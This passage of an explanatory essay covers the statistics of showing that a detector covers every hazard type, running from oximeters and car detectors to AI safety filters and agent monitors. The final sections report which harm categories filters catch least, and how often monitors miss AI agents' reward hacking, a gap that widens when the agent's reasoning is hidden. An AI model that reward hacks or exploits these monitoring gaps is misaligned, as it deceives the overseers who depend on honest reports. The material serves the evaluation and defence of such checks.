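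The fairness argument is that patients with dark skin shouldn't face a much higher chance of having low oxygen missed because a device works better on other people. They usually can't choose the oximeter, and may not know that it works less well for them. This argument depends less on evidence about deaths than the argument from total harm does. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that missed low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients, but that there was too little evidence to draw firm conclusions about unequal effects on their health. If better studies showed that the misses rarely hurt anyone, the unfairness would matter less too.

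Fairness can mean limiting the gap between groups or setting a minimum for every group, and these definitions can lead to different choices of device. Suppose 800 low-oxygen events occur in patients with lighter skin and 200 in patients with darker skin, and that three devices have the same false alarm rate.

| Device | Detected, lighter skin | Detected, darker skin | Missed, lighter | Missed, darker | Total missed |
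|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Q | 85% | 85% | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| R | 94% | 90% | 48 | 20 | 68 |

A rule that allowed no gap between the groups would accept only Q, which misses more events in both groups than R does. A minimum of 90% for each group would accept only R, which also has the fewest misses in total. If R didn't exist, a hospital that chose Q over P would have ten fewer misses among patients with darker skin but 80 more among patients with lighter skin. Many people who care about fairness would refuse that trade.

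The results from Philips and Masimo suggest that a device like R is possible. If so, fairness would mainly require testing and redesign rather than worse detection for other patients. Requiring a minimum detection rate for low oxygen in each skin-tone group, at a stated false alarm rate, would push manufacturers towards such a device more directly than the FDA's limits on bias. Each group in the test would have to be large enough to measure its detection rate.

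## How many tests a worst-case claim needs

A laboratory estimates a detection rate by staging events and counting how many the detector catches. A detector that catches ten test fires out of ten may catch 99% of such fires in use, but one that catches only 85% would also catch all ten about one time in five. Anyone who relies on worst-case coverage has to rule out such luck for every hazard type, including types that are rare or dangerous to stage.

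### Tests for a single type

If a detector catches a share $p$ of a type's events and the tests are independent, it catches all of $n$ test events with probability $p^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at least $m$, the laboratory needs enough tests that a detector below $m$ would get through without a miss at most 5% of the time:

$$m^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln m}$$

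For a 90% detection rate, this gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29 tests. A 99% rate requires 299 tests, and a 99.9% rate requires 2,995. A quick approximation is three divided by the highest acceptable miss rate.

The laboratory needs more tests if it allows some misses. *SafeRestore* (2026), a paper on restoring industrial images, lists the number of tests needed for 90% and 95%, and the last column gives the result of the same calculation for 99%.

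| Misses allowed | To show 90% | To show 95% | To show 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

Engineers who look for cracks in aircraft and spacecraft know the first of these figures well. *Optimizing Probability of Detection Point Estimate Demonstration* (Koshti, 2017) says that NASA normally qualifies special inspection procedures on a set of 29 flaws of about the same size. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, a chapter of a handbook on designing structures that tolerate damage, calls this the "29 out of 29" method and criticises it. A procedure that finds 97.6% of cracks has only an even chance of passing, and one that finds 99.5% still fails about one time in seven. Passing supports a claim of no more than 90% detection, even for a perfect procedure.

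If the procedure misses one crack, the handbook requires the laboratory to test at least 17 more, to reach 45 found out of 46. But adding tests only after a failure gives the procedure a second chance. A procedure that finds exactly 90% of cracks passes in the first round 4.7% of the time and in the second round another 2.5% of the time, so the real confidence is about 93%. The laboratory can avoid this by fixing the number of tests and allowed misses in advance.

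The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which video frames rarely are. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the example of an aircraft braking system that recognises No Entry signs at airports. If the camera misses a sign in one frame, it will often miss it in the next, so a thousand frames of one sign may provide little more evidence than one test.

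Pai calculates that checking the miss rate for this one kind of sign takes at least 26,393 independent images. The number is so large because he wants to measure the rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. He notes that his formula is pessimistic. Under the usual normal approximation, about 6,800 images would be enough at a miss rate of 10%, still far more than 29.

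Reusing old tests saves effort, but the old tests have to be sound. NASA lets certified inspectors use standard methods without testing each inspector, because it assumes they can find cracks of certain standard sizes at least 90% of the time. *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) traced these sizes to the early 1970s. The original analysis contained mathematical errors and made inspectors look more capable than they were, and some of the sizes came from undocumented judgement or unnamed data. NASA has used the sizes successfully in many programmes, but that is weaker evidence for a 90% detection rate than a sound test.

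### Tests for every type

With 11 hazard types, a laboratory needs 11 × 29 = 319 tests to show 90% detection of each, or 3,289 to show 99%. These totals assume the detector never misses. A detector that catches 99.5% of every type would pass all 319 tests only 20% of the time. If the laboratory instead ran 61 tests per type and allowed two misses in each, the same detector would pass for all 11 types 96% of the time, and the claim would be just as strong.

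Whether the laboratory also has to raise its confidence level depends on what it claims. If it approves a detector only after a pass on all 11 types, a detector with a blind spot can be approved only if it passes that type by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. If it certifies each type separately, a detector just below 90% on every type has 11 chances to pass by luck, and would wrongly receive at least one certificate about 41% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes 52 tests per type.

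*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), on AI in clinical decisions, shows how much weaker each claim can become when a paper makes many separate ones. One category had 42 cases and no errors. If that were the only claim, the upper limit on the error rate would be 6.9% with 95% confidence. The paper uses a much stricter confidence level to allow for its many claims, which raises the limit to 21.6%.

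Often there aren't enough events. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) divides a diabetes dataset by combinations of characteristics, and almost half of the groups have fewer than 25 samples. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) estimates that software for sorting users' requests needs roughly 120 examples of each kind of request to support a separate guarantee for that kind. In one dataset, only the most common kind, with 167 examples, supported a guarantee, and in another the most common kind had only 16 examples.

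The latter paper suggests pooling information from similar classes. This works if a rare type resembles the others, but a blind spot is a type on which the detector does unusually badly, and pooling can make that type look normal.

A small sample can also dominate a safety estimate. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) estimated how often a self-driving car would fail to brake for a stopped car because its detector missed it. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. After allowing for sampling error, the estimate used miss rates of 6.7% for ordinary scenes and 11.0% for crowded ones. A crash requires at least 14 misses during one approach, so the result is very sensitive to the miss rate. Crowded scenes accounted for 89% of the estimated risk, although they made up at most 4.3% of all scenes and the detector's observed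 miss rate was slightly lower in them.

Testing more frames of crowded scenes might remove most of that risk from the estimate without any change to the car. The true risk could also be higher than they calculated, because their formula for sampling error is unreliable with only three misses. An exact calculation gives a limit of about 15% instead of 11%, which would make the estimate for crowded scenes more than 15 times as high.

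An authority has several options when a type has too few tests. The strictest is to withhold approval altogether. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) takes this approach with software that monitors surgery. The software never gives a confirmation if any group it must certify is too small. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* withholds the certificate only for the group that is too small and keeps the one for the whole population.

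The authority can also limit what the detector does with that type. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) tested software that suppresses alarms in intensive care. The software met its overall error limit of 5%, but its error rate was 7.5% (16 of 213) when there was no usable pulse signal, compared with 2.9% (180 of 6,133) when all signals were present. These counts include some events more than once. The group without a usable pulse signal was too small to certify separately, but never suppressing alarms in that group would have little downside.

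### Why the lowest score is usually too low

Suppose a detector catches exactly 90% of each of 11 types, and a laboratory tests each type 100 times. By chance, some types will score 93% and others 87%. The laboratory reports the lowest score, which will average about 85% even though the detector has no blind spot. A rule that required a score of at least 85% on every type would reject this detector 36% of the time.

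| Tests per type | Average lowest score of 11 types, true rate 90% |
|---|---|
| 29 | about 80% |
| 100 | about 85% |
| 1,000 | about 88.5% |

Adding types lowers the expected minimum further, so two detectors' lowest scores are comparable only if the laboratory tested both on the same types and equally often. Fairness measures have the same problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common measures of the gap between groups are too high on average, because chance differences add to the real ones.

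A laboratory can check a low score by testing that type again and using only the new results. If the first score was low by chance, the new one will average 90%. But retesting only the lowest type can miss a real blind spot that scored well by chance the first time. A type with a true rate of 80% scores 86% or more in about 8% of 100-event tests. Giving a confidence limit for every type deals with both problems, because it shows how far each score might be from the true rate.

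A good detector can also score low on a type that is hard to detect, such as the simulated gas leak that no detector position could catch quickly. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) points out that the best achievable result also differs between groups of patients, which makes "worst case" difficult to define.

### Who should draw the types

Suppose a detector catches 90% of a hazard type, and the rule requires 85%. The type may consist of two parts, one with 80% of the events and a detection rate of 99%, and another with 20% of the events and a rate of 54%:

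$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.54 = 0.90$$

The detector passes if this counts as one type under the rule and fails if it counts as two. If types are split until every event is its own type, any detector that has ever missed an event has a worst-case coverage of zero. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as darkness or rain, give 32 combinations, and showing 90% detection in each requires 928 tests in total. Ten conditions give 1,024 combinations and require 29,696 tests.

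Manufacturers know their sensors' weaknesses best, but they benefit from broad types that hide those weaknesses. A regulator is more independent but may not know which differences matter. People who face the hazard, such as road workers in reflective clothing, may know of conditions that neither has considered. It makes sense for the regulator to define the types, accept proposals from anyone, and fix the list before testing starts.

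A reasonable rule would be to split a type if the regulator has a specific reason to expect a different detection rate in one part, and that part accounts for enough harm to justify 29 or more extra tests. The reason could be physical, such as the size of smoke particles, or could come from past misses. If fairness is the concern, the regulator can also separate groups of people whose individual risk matters even if their share of total harm is small.

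Laboratories should publish results for individual events where secrecy and privacy allow, so that others can regroup them. But someone who tries enough groupings will find a group with poor detection by chance, so such a group needs new tests before anyone calls it a blind spot.

The choice of types also affects how developers improve a detector. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared different ways of grouping the data used to train image and text classifiers. Some groupings made results fairer, while others lowered accuracy on the worst group and widened the gap between groups. A poorly chosen list of types can therefore make a detector worse as well as hide a weakness.

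A tail average protects every group above a chosen size without needing a list of them. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* also uses it in reverse, to find the smallest group size for which good performance is guaranteed. In the example above, the detector reaches 85% on every group that makes up at least 64% of events, so a regulator who wants to protect groups of 20% would see that it falls short. The method still depends on the recorded characteristics, so it can't separate the two parts if nobody recorded the difference between them.

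### Hazards that nobody has listed

Incident reports can show how common unlisted hazard types are. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this while working on wartime codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If $N$ reports include $N_1$ types that have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about

$$\frac{N_1}{N}$$

If a regulator has 200 reports and 12 types appear only once, the estimate is 12/200, or 6%. That is the share of reports whose type would be new to someone who had only the other 199.

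The figure is rough, since chance could easily have made the count 7 or 17, which would give 3.5% or 8.5%. It is also valid only if future incidents resemble past ones, which they won't if a plant installs a new process or an attacker changes method. Classifying incidents more finely produces more types that occur once, which raises the estimate. The reports also contain only incidents that somebody noticed, so if the detector is the main source of reports, incidents in its blind spots will be missing.

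With those reservations, the estimate and a per-type minimum together give a lower bound on average coverage. If a detector catches at least 90% of every listed type, and 6% of incidents are of unlisted types that it might miss completely, its average coverage is at least 0.94 × 0.90, or 84.6%. They don't give a similar bound on harm, because the estimate doesn't indicate how deadly the unlisted types will be.

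The car industry has a standard called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) for hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera misreading a scene. Engineers evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

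Salay and colleagues include the unknown hazards as a separate term in their safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. If $\gamma_i$ is the limit on the probability of a crash from the $i$-th listed pattern of detector errors, the limit for the whole detector is

$$\gamma = \gamma_{\text{res}} + \sum_i \gamma_i$$

where $\gamma_{\text{res}}$ covers everything not on the list. As a basis for this residual term they suggest a US government list of pre-crash scenarios, which accounts for 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles and leaves 0.6%. That is a share of crashes, so an engineer would still have to multiply it by a crash rate. It also assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers. In their own example, which covers only one crash pattern, Salay and colleagues leave the residual term without a value.

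The 0.6% covers unlisted crash situations but not unlisted causes of missed detections. If a car hits a pedestrian because a reflective jacket prevented detection, the crash is a familiar kind with an unfamiliar cause. In this safety case, the jacket would count as an ordinary condition, because that category includes every condition the engineers haven't named. Salay and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose separating unnamed difficult conditions from truly ordinary ones.

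More testing may not help much if there are very many rare hazards. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of them before release could be unaffordable, even for a car that has handled every known hazard. Turing's estimate can help reveal this problem. If a regulator has 2,000 reports and 120 types have appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next report is of a new type is 6%. This is the same as it was with 200 reports, so the additional reports have not brought the list closer to completion.

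### Directing tests to risky conditions

With a limited budget, testers can look for failures where they expect them. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes a protocol for this called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage. A slice is a named part of the test data, such as night scenes. Hüger, who works at the automotive software company CARIAD, tried it on pedestrian detection in five steps:

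1. He asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, for risky conditions, then reviewed its list and kept six that he could identify automatically.
2. He gave each slice a weight based on how severe a miss would be, how common the condition is, how hard pedestrians are to detect in it and how likely people are to trust the detector too much.
3. He used simple signals to assign 1,000 camera images to slices. Dark pixels marked night scenes, for example, and a detected person close to a vehicle marked a possible obstruction.
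4. He added up the weights of each image's slices and selected the 200 images with the highest scores.
5. He compared the detector's output with the dataset's own labels and reported how well the selected images covered each slice.

Pedestrians near vehicles had the highest weight, 0.23, followed by night scenes at 0.19. Hüger measured the share of selected images that belonged to a risky slice and contained at least one missed pedestrian. That share was 34.0% for 200 random images, 35.0% for a simple set of manual rules and 98.5% for the protocol.

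The comparison is less impressive than it looks. Of the 1,000 images, 634 had a score of zero, so only about 37% of randomly chosen images could count as successes, however badly the detector performed. Failures were also easy to find, because this small detector missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random set. Hüger says his measure describes how productive the search was, not how safe the detector is.

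A more serious weakness is that three of the slices depend on the detector's own output. The detector has to detect a person before the protocol can mark that person as small, partly hidden or in a crowd. An image in which it detects nobody, though people are present, scores zero unless the image is also dark, blurred or full of glare, so the protocol can miss the images in which the detector fails completely. Hüger warns that the tags and the detector may share failures, and he recommends keeping random samples as a control.

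The protocol also can't supply evidence that isn't in the data. The 1,000 images included two night scenes and three with glare. The selected set contained both night scenes but none of the glare images, although the manual rules had found all three. At two night scenes per 1,000 images, collecting 29 would take about 14,500 images, and some of those scenes might contain no pedestrians.

For such cases, Hüger's rule is to report the result but state that the slice has too little evidence. He doesn't define how much evidence is enough, and a confidence limit would make the warning more precise. A detector that found the pedestrian in both of two night scenes could still miss up to 78% of pedestrians at night. *SafeRestore* follows a similar rule but sets a minimum number of images. One of its checks needed at least 19 images and had only 10 to 13, so the paper gives the result without a guarantee.

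### Averages depend on the tests too

An average depends on the mix of events in the test just as much as worst-case coverage depends on the list of types, which critics call arbitrary. Detector A's average in the first example falls from 96.9% to 67.7% if the laboratory tests each of the three types equally often. Pai makes a related point about aircraft, where the miss rate can change over time if the mix of scenes changes. With a separate rate for each type, an engineer can recalculate the average for a new mix without repeating the tests.

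A laboratory that can draw events at random from actual use needs fewer tests to establish average coverage than worst-case coverage, and it doesn't have to list event types. With 299 tests and no misses, it can show at least 99% average coverage with 95% confidence. Showing the same for each of 11 types takes 3,289 tests. But random samples of real hazards are hard to obtain, because nobody can stage real gas leaks at random and recorded incidents leave out those that nobody noticed.

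The advantage also shrinks when the average is weighted by harm. In the first example, the third type made up 1% of events but caused about a third of the possible deaths. A 10-point error in its detection rate changes average coverage by 0.1 points but harm-weighted coverage by 3.4. A random sample of 299 events would include about three of that type. If the detection rates are equally uncertain for all three types, an engineer should use about a third of the tests on the third type to estimate harm-weighted coverage most precisely.

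## How evenly AI detectors cover types of harm

Companies that offer AI chatbots and agents run detectors to catch harmful use. The hazard types here are kinds of request, such as asking for help with a scam, or kinds of misbehaviour by the AI system itself. Writing a harmful request is much easier than staging a fire or a gas leak, so researchers can compare many detectors on many types at once.

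### What the detectors read and return

An *input filter* reads the user's request, and an *output filter* reads the model's answer, usually together with the request. Both return a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", which the company can use to block the exchange. Some filters are small models trained only for this task, while others are general-purpose language models instructed to judge whether a text is harmful.

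When a filter has more than two verdicts, the company using it must decide which ones count as harmful. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, for example, can label a request "controversial". Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) found in *BELLS-O* that it catches 94.9% of harmful requests if "controversial" counts as harmful, and 82.3% if it doesn't. The stricter setting caused no false alarms on 300 clearly harmless requests, but the test included no borderline requests, where a stricter setting is most likely to cause them.

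An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. A monitor, usually another language model, reads a record of the agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning. In the narrowest view in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), the monitor receives only the task specification and the agent's final report. One version of the monitor separately rates whether the agent completed the task and whether it manipulated its visible score. Only the manipulation rating can raise an alarm, which should make the monitor less likely to flag an honest failure.

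Monitors that return a score need a threshold for flagging runs. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 2% of honest runs, then counted how many dishonest runs it flagged. One threshold was based on only 187 honest runs, so it depended on the three or four highest scores.

### The BELLS-O benchmark

BELLS-O covers 33 systems from 17 developers. Waibl and colleagues tested 24 of the systems as input filters and 23 as output filters, and used the rest only in separate tests of disguised requests. The researchers don't work for companies that sell filters, and they received a grant from the UK AI Security Institute.

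The input test has 100 harmful requests in each of 11 categories, plus the 300 harmless ones. In most categories, the researchers wrote 30 of the requests by hand, took 40 from existing datasets and generated 30 with a language model. Two of the researchers approved every request. The output test pairs the same requests with harmful answers from a model without safety training, but leaves out hate speech.

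In a first run, a filter built on a small Mistral model scored about 97%, well ahead of the other systems. Another Mistral model had generated the synthetic requests, and the researchers suspected that the filter was responding to that model's style. When they had a different model reword those requests, the filter's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

The best systems catch 93% to 96% of harmful texts. The table shows selected results for input filters.

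| Input filter | Overall detection | False alarms | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | 85.0%, hate speech |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 74.6%, hate speech |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 0.3% | 81.0%, self-harm |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 1.7% | 80.0%, privacy |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 92.9% | 0.3% | 81.4%, integrity and quality |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 73.0%, integrity and quality |
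| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 0.3% | 64.4%, hate speech |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 87.6% | 0.1% | 61.2%, harmful manipulation |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 42.2%, hate speech |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.0%, privacy and cyber |

Qwen3Guard has both the highest average and the highest minimum across categories, so it would be the first choice by either test. The system with the second-highest average, gpt-oss-120b, ranks only ninth by its lowest category. Requiring 80% in every category would exclude gpt-oss-120b and leave seven of the 24 systems, while requiring 90% would exclude all 24.

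Lakera Guard and GPT-5.2 have almost the same detection rate, but Lakera Guard gives about 60 times as many false alarms. Most systems give very few, so differences in false alarms rarely explain the other differences in the table.

The researchers ran nearly every system five times, and the results hardly varied. But in a single run about six months earlier, GPT-5.2's detection rate was 4.3 points higher, and the rate for a filter called ThinkGuard was 9 points lower. ThinkGuard runs on the researchers' own machines, so its rate probably differed because of the test settings rather than a change to the filter. Five runs under the same settings don't show how much the results depend on those settings.

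### Weaknesses of one filter and weaknesses of all

Waibl and colleagues define a blind spot as a category in which a system's detection rate is at least 20 percentage points below its overall rate on the same test. They found 30 blind spots, 21 in the input test and nine in the output test. Twelve systems had at least one, and four of them accounted for 19 of the 30.

NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard has a good average detection rate that hides blind spots in two categories. It misses 12.4% of harmful requests overall but 38.8% of those for harmful manipulation, which includes scams, phishing and misinformation. The other blind spot is integrity and quality, which covers cheating, plagiarism, false credentials and spam. Its detection rate averages 93.4% across the remaining nine categories.

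A blind spot in this sense is specific to one system, but a category can also be hard for every system. The average over all 24 systems doesn't distinguish these cases well because a few very weak filters pull it down, so the next table adds the average for the nine systems with an overall rate above 92%, and the best result from any system.

| Category (input test) | All 24 systems | Nine best systems | Best result | Blind spots |
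|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity and quality | 65.7% | 84.2% | 89.0% | 7 |
| Hate speech | 73.3% | 83.2% | 91.0% | 2 |
| Harmful manipulation | 74.4% | 92.2% | 95.8% | 4 |
| Privacy | 76.1% | 91.5% | 98.2% | 3 |
| Self-harm | 77.6% | 86.6% | 96.2% | 3 |
| Cyber | 85.9% | 97.7% | 100% | 1 |
| Sexual content | 86.5% | 97.6% | 100% | 0 |
| Illegal activities | 86.9% | 96.7% | 98.6% | 1 |
| Physical harm | 90.1% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 0 |
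| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 90.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0 |
| Harm to minors | 90.6% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0 |

Hate speech and "integrity and quality" are hard even for good filters. Harmful manipulation and privacy look almost as hard in the first column, but the best filters catch more than nine in ten of these requests. A company whose filter is weak on scams can therefore switch to a better one, while a company worried about hate speech has fewer good choices. Self-harm falls between these two groups.

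Some of the shared weakness may come from disagreement about what counts as harmful. A developer who sees no danger in homework help would not train a filter to stop it, and BELLS-O would count each unflagged request as a miss. Most of the hate speech prompts are statements rather than requests, so a filter built to detect requests for harmful help may not flag them.

All 24 systems did worse on the handwritten prompts than on those from existing datasets. For ethical reasons, the researchers wrote no prompts about harm to minors by hand and instead generated 70 of the 100 in that category. The high rates there may therefore partly reflect easier prompts.

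The 20-point rule also leaves out some serious gaps. ShieldGemma catches no privacy or cyber requests, but it has no blind spots under the rule because no category can fall 20 points below its overall detection rate of 18.3%. Qwen3Guard misses 15% of hate speech, about three times its overall miss rate of 5.1%, but the gap is only 10 points. Comparing the ratios of miss rates would reveal more about good filters, because a category with slightly lower detection can have several times the overall miss rate. With 100 prompts per category, chance alone seldom produces a 20-point gap, though it can push a true gap of 15 points above 20.

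A known gap may be acceptable if the company doesn't need the filter to cover it. Microsoft's Azure text filter caught 90% of hate speech, 93% of sexual content and 90% of self-harm requests, but only 7% of cyber requests and 13% of privacy requests. The filter ran only once, so these figures are rougher than the rest. It seems suited to catching abusive posts, so it could work well on a discussion forum but badly at screening requests to a coding assistant.

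### Whether another filter covers the gap

Some models catch much more harm as output filters than as input filters. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught only 38.2% of requests about self-harm, its largest blind spot as an input filter, but it caught 89.0% of the answers as an output filter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 48.6% to 96.0% on privacy. Nemotron barely improved on harmful manipulation, from 61.2% to 64.3%, so running it on both requests and answers might still miss most of what it misses on requests alone.

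A company can improve coverage by running both Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b on every request and blocking whatever either flags. In each category, the pair catches at least as much as the better of the two filters. It would catch at least 95.8% of harmful manipulation and 94.9% of harmful requests overall, however much the filters' misses overlap. The false alarm rate would be at most about 0.4% in this test. But gpt-oss-120b took 0.72 seconds per request, compared with 0.16 for Nemotron, and the pair might still miss up to 17% of hate speech.

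The chatbot is another layer, since it may refuse a request that the filter missed. The *ChatGPT agent* system card reports that OpenAI's recent models do almost perfectly on the company's standard set of disallowed requests, but that the set has become too easy to show small changes in safety. A high refusal rate on that set is weak evidence that the chatbot will refuse the particular requests a filter misses, especially if the same model acts as both chatbot and filter.

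### Changing the mix of requests

The overall rate in BELLS-O weights all 11 categories almost equally, with small differences because it leaves out prompts for which a system returned no verdict. Real users don't spread their harmful requests evenly over these categories, and a homework service will see a different mix from a companionship app. Waibl and colleagues didn't test real traffic, so any other weights are hypothetical, but fairly small changes to the weights can reverse a ranking.

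GPT-5.2 is ahead of Nemotron overall, by 89.5% to 87.6%. On hate speech, sexual content and self-harm together, GPT-5.2 averages 74.7% and Nemotron 90.3%. On the other eight categories, GPT-5.2 averages 95.1% and Nemotron 86.7%. Let $s$ be the share of harmful requests that fall in the first three categories, spread evenly within each group. The two filters then catch equally many when

$$95.1(1-s) + 74.7s = 86.7(1-s) + 90.3s$$

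which gives $s = 0.35$. In the benchmark, the three categories make up 27% of harmful requests. If they made up 60%, Nemotron would catch about 89% and GPT-5.2 about 83%.

The same effect complicates comparisons between the input and output tests. GPT-5.2's overall rate rises from 89.5% on requests to 95.4% on answers, but the output test leaves out hate speech, GPT-5.2's worst category. Without hate speech, its rate on requests would be 92.0%.

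Harmless requests matter even more in practice because they make up most of the traffic. Suppose a company receives a million requests and 1,000 are harmful. At the rates in the benchmark, gpt-oss-120b would catch 935 of them and raise about 3,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in four would be real. Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms in 300 tries, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 1.3%, which would mean 13,000 false alarms. The benchmark therefore can't show which filter would raise more false alarms.

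### Weighting misses by harm

Overall rates also count every miss equally. Ministral 3B and PolyGuard-Qwen both catch 92.9% of harmful requests, but Ministral misses 5% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, while PolyGuard-Qwen misses 1%. If a miss in that category did 100 times as much harm as any other, Ministral would leave more than three times as much residual risk as PolyGuard-Qwen. The difference in that category comes from only four prompts, though, so a company that cares most about it would need to test it much more thoroughly.

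Research on self-driving cars has more developed methods of weighting misses. Ceccarelli and Montecchi, for example, weighted objects near the car. *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (2025) explains why a car's overall detection rate can mislead. On a motorway, a car doesn't need to detect vehicles beyond the central barrier, but it must detect the one just ahead. The time until two vehicles would collide is a common measure of how much an object matters. Used alone, this measure fails when the vehicles are travelling a few metres apart at the same speed, because the time is then infinite.

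Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, combine several such measures. For an object that would hit the car in $t$ seconds, they calculate a *criticality* of

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3(t-2.5)}}$$

This is about 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four. They use similar formulas for near misses and for vehicles approaching from behind, and take the highest of the results. Any pedestrian within about 5 or 6 metres gets a criticality of 1, because people can change direction suddenly.

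They then estimate the *severity* of a collision on a scale from 0 to 1, using models that other researchers fitted to real crashes. The weight $w$ of a missed object is its criticality times its severity, and an object that the car detects has a weight of zero. With the worst miss first, the safety score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{16w_0 + 4w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}{16c_0 + 4c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}$$

The factors of 16 and 4 stop many easy detections from cancelling out one dangerous miss. Suppose a car detects four objects with a criticality of 0.1 each, but misses a fifth with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.9. Its detection rate is 80%, but its safety score is only $1 - 14.4/16.7$, or 0.14.

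Gamerdinger and colleagues simulated only collisions, using artificial sensor models that they could set to miss objects. In one example, a car approached an intersection without detecting another vehicle coming from the left. Over 28 frames, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, a standard measure that combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Across 159 accidents, the average detection rate was 95.0% and the average safety score was 0.70. The results show that the safety score responds to dangerous misses, but not how often real detectors make them.

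When there is only one object and the car misses it, the criticality cancels out of the formula, so the score is the same whether the object is one second away or four. The severity scale also compresses differences in harm. At 50 km/h, the underlying crash model gives a 30-year-old pedestrian a 3% chance of dying and a 70-year-old a 19% chance, but their severity scores are 0.60 and 0.72. The scale also stops at 1, so it can't represent an event that kills 50 people.

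Designers of AI filters would find it harder to weight misses in this way. Car engineers can estimate severity from crash records, but records of what happens after a filter misses a request about phishing or a pathogen would be much harder to collect, so the weights would depend mostly on judgement.

### Monitors of AI agents

Tests of agent monitors cover fewer types of misbehaviour, and many concentrate on *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score on a task without doing the work properly. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) provides 3,632 examples of reward hacking from 331 computer tasks. It compares GPT-5.4's ratings of how suspicious these runs looked with its ratings of 2,352 legitimate runs.

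At a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor caught 82% of the hacks when given the agent's full reasoning, but 44% when given only the actions and their results. A company that stores its agents' actions but not their reasoning may therefore have a much weaker monitor than the 82% figure suggests.

The results by type use the same kind of ranking score as the chest X-ray study, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers removed explicit mentions of hacking from the reasoning, this score fell most, by 0.04, for hacks that closely resemble legitimate work, such as oversimplifying an algorithm. Over all types, a drop of only 0.02 accompanied a fall in detection from 82% to 62%, so detection of the hacks that most resemble legitimate work may have fallen even more. Their detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate would show this more clearly.

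A monitor can also be weaker on some agents than on others. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Claude Haiku 4.5 monitored two sets of models on the same coding benchmark without seeing their reasoning. It caught 86% of 232 hacks by gpt-oss-20b, but only 61% of 294 hacks by models the researchers had trained to have a particular character. The combined rate of 72% describes neither group well. A company that tests its monitor on one model and then uses it on another can't assume the detection rate will be the same.

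In that experiment, access to the reasoning made no difference when Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 was the monitor. It raised Haiku's detection rate on one benchmark and lowered it on the other. The large benefit in *Terminal Wrench* may therefore not apply to every monitor and task.

False alarm rates can also vary by type of run. An agent that fails honestly can look suspicious, so a monitor that flags such failures may still have a low false alarm rate on successful runs. *Hacking or Just Failing?* therefore marks a monitor down if its false alarm rate is more than 10 points higher on honest failures than on honest successes. The more capable monitor in the study was better at separating hacking from honest failure. The study measured capability by having the same models attempt the task themselves. Google's Gemini completed it in nine of ten attempts, one much smaller model in two, and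 another in none.

Small differences in false alarm rates matter when a monitor covers a large company's agents. According to AiNews.com's *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI monitors tens of millions of interactions by its internal coding agents for actions that depart from what the user wanted or break company policy. With 10 million interactions, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alarms.

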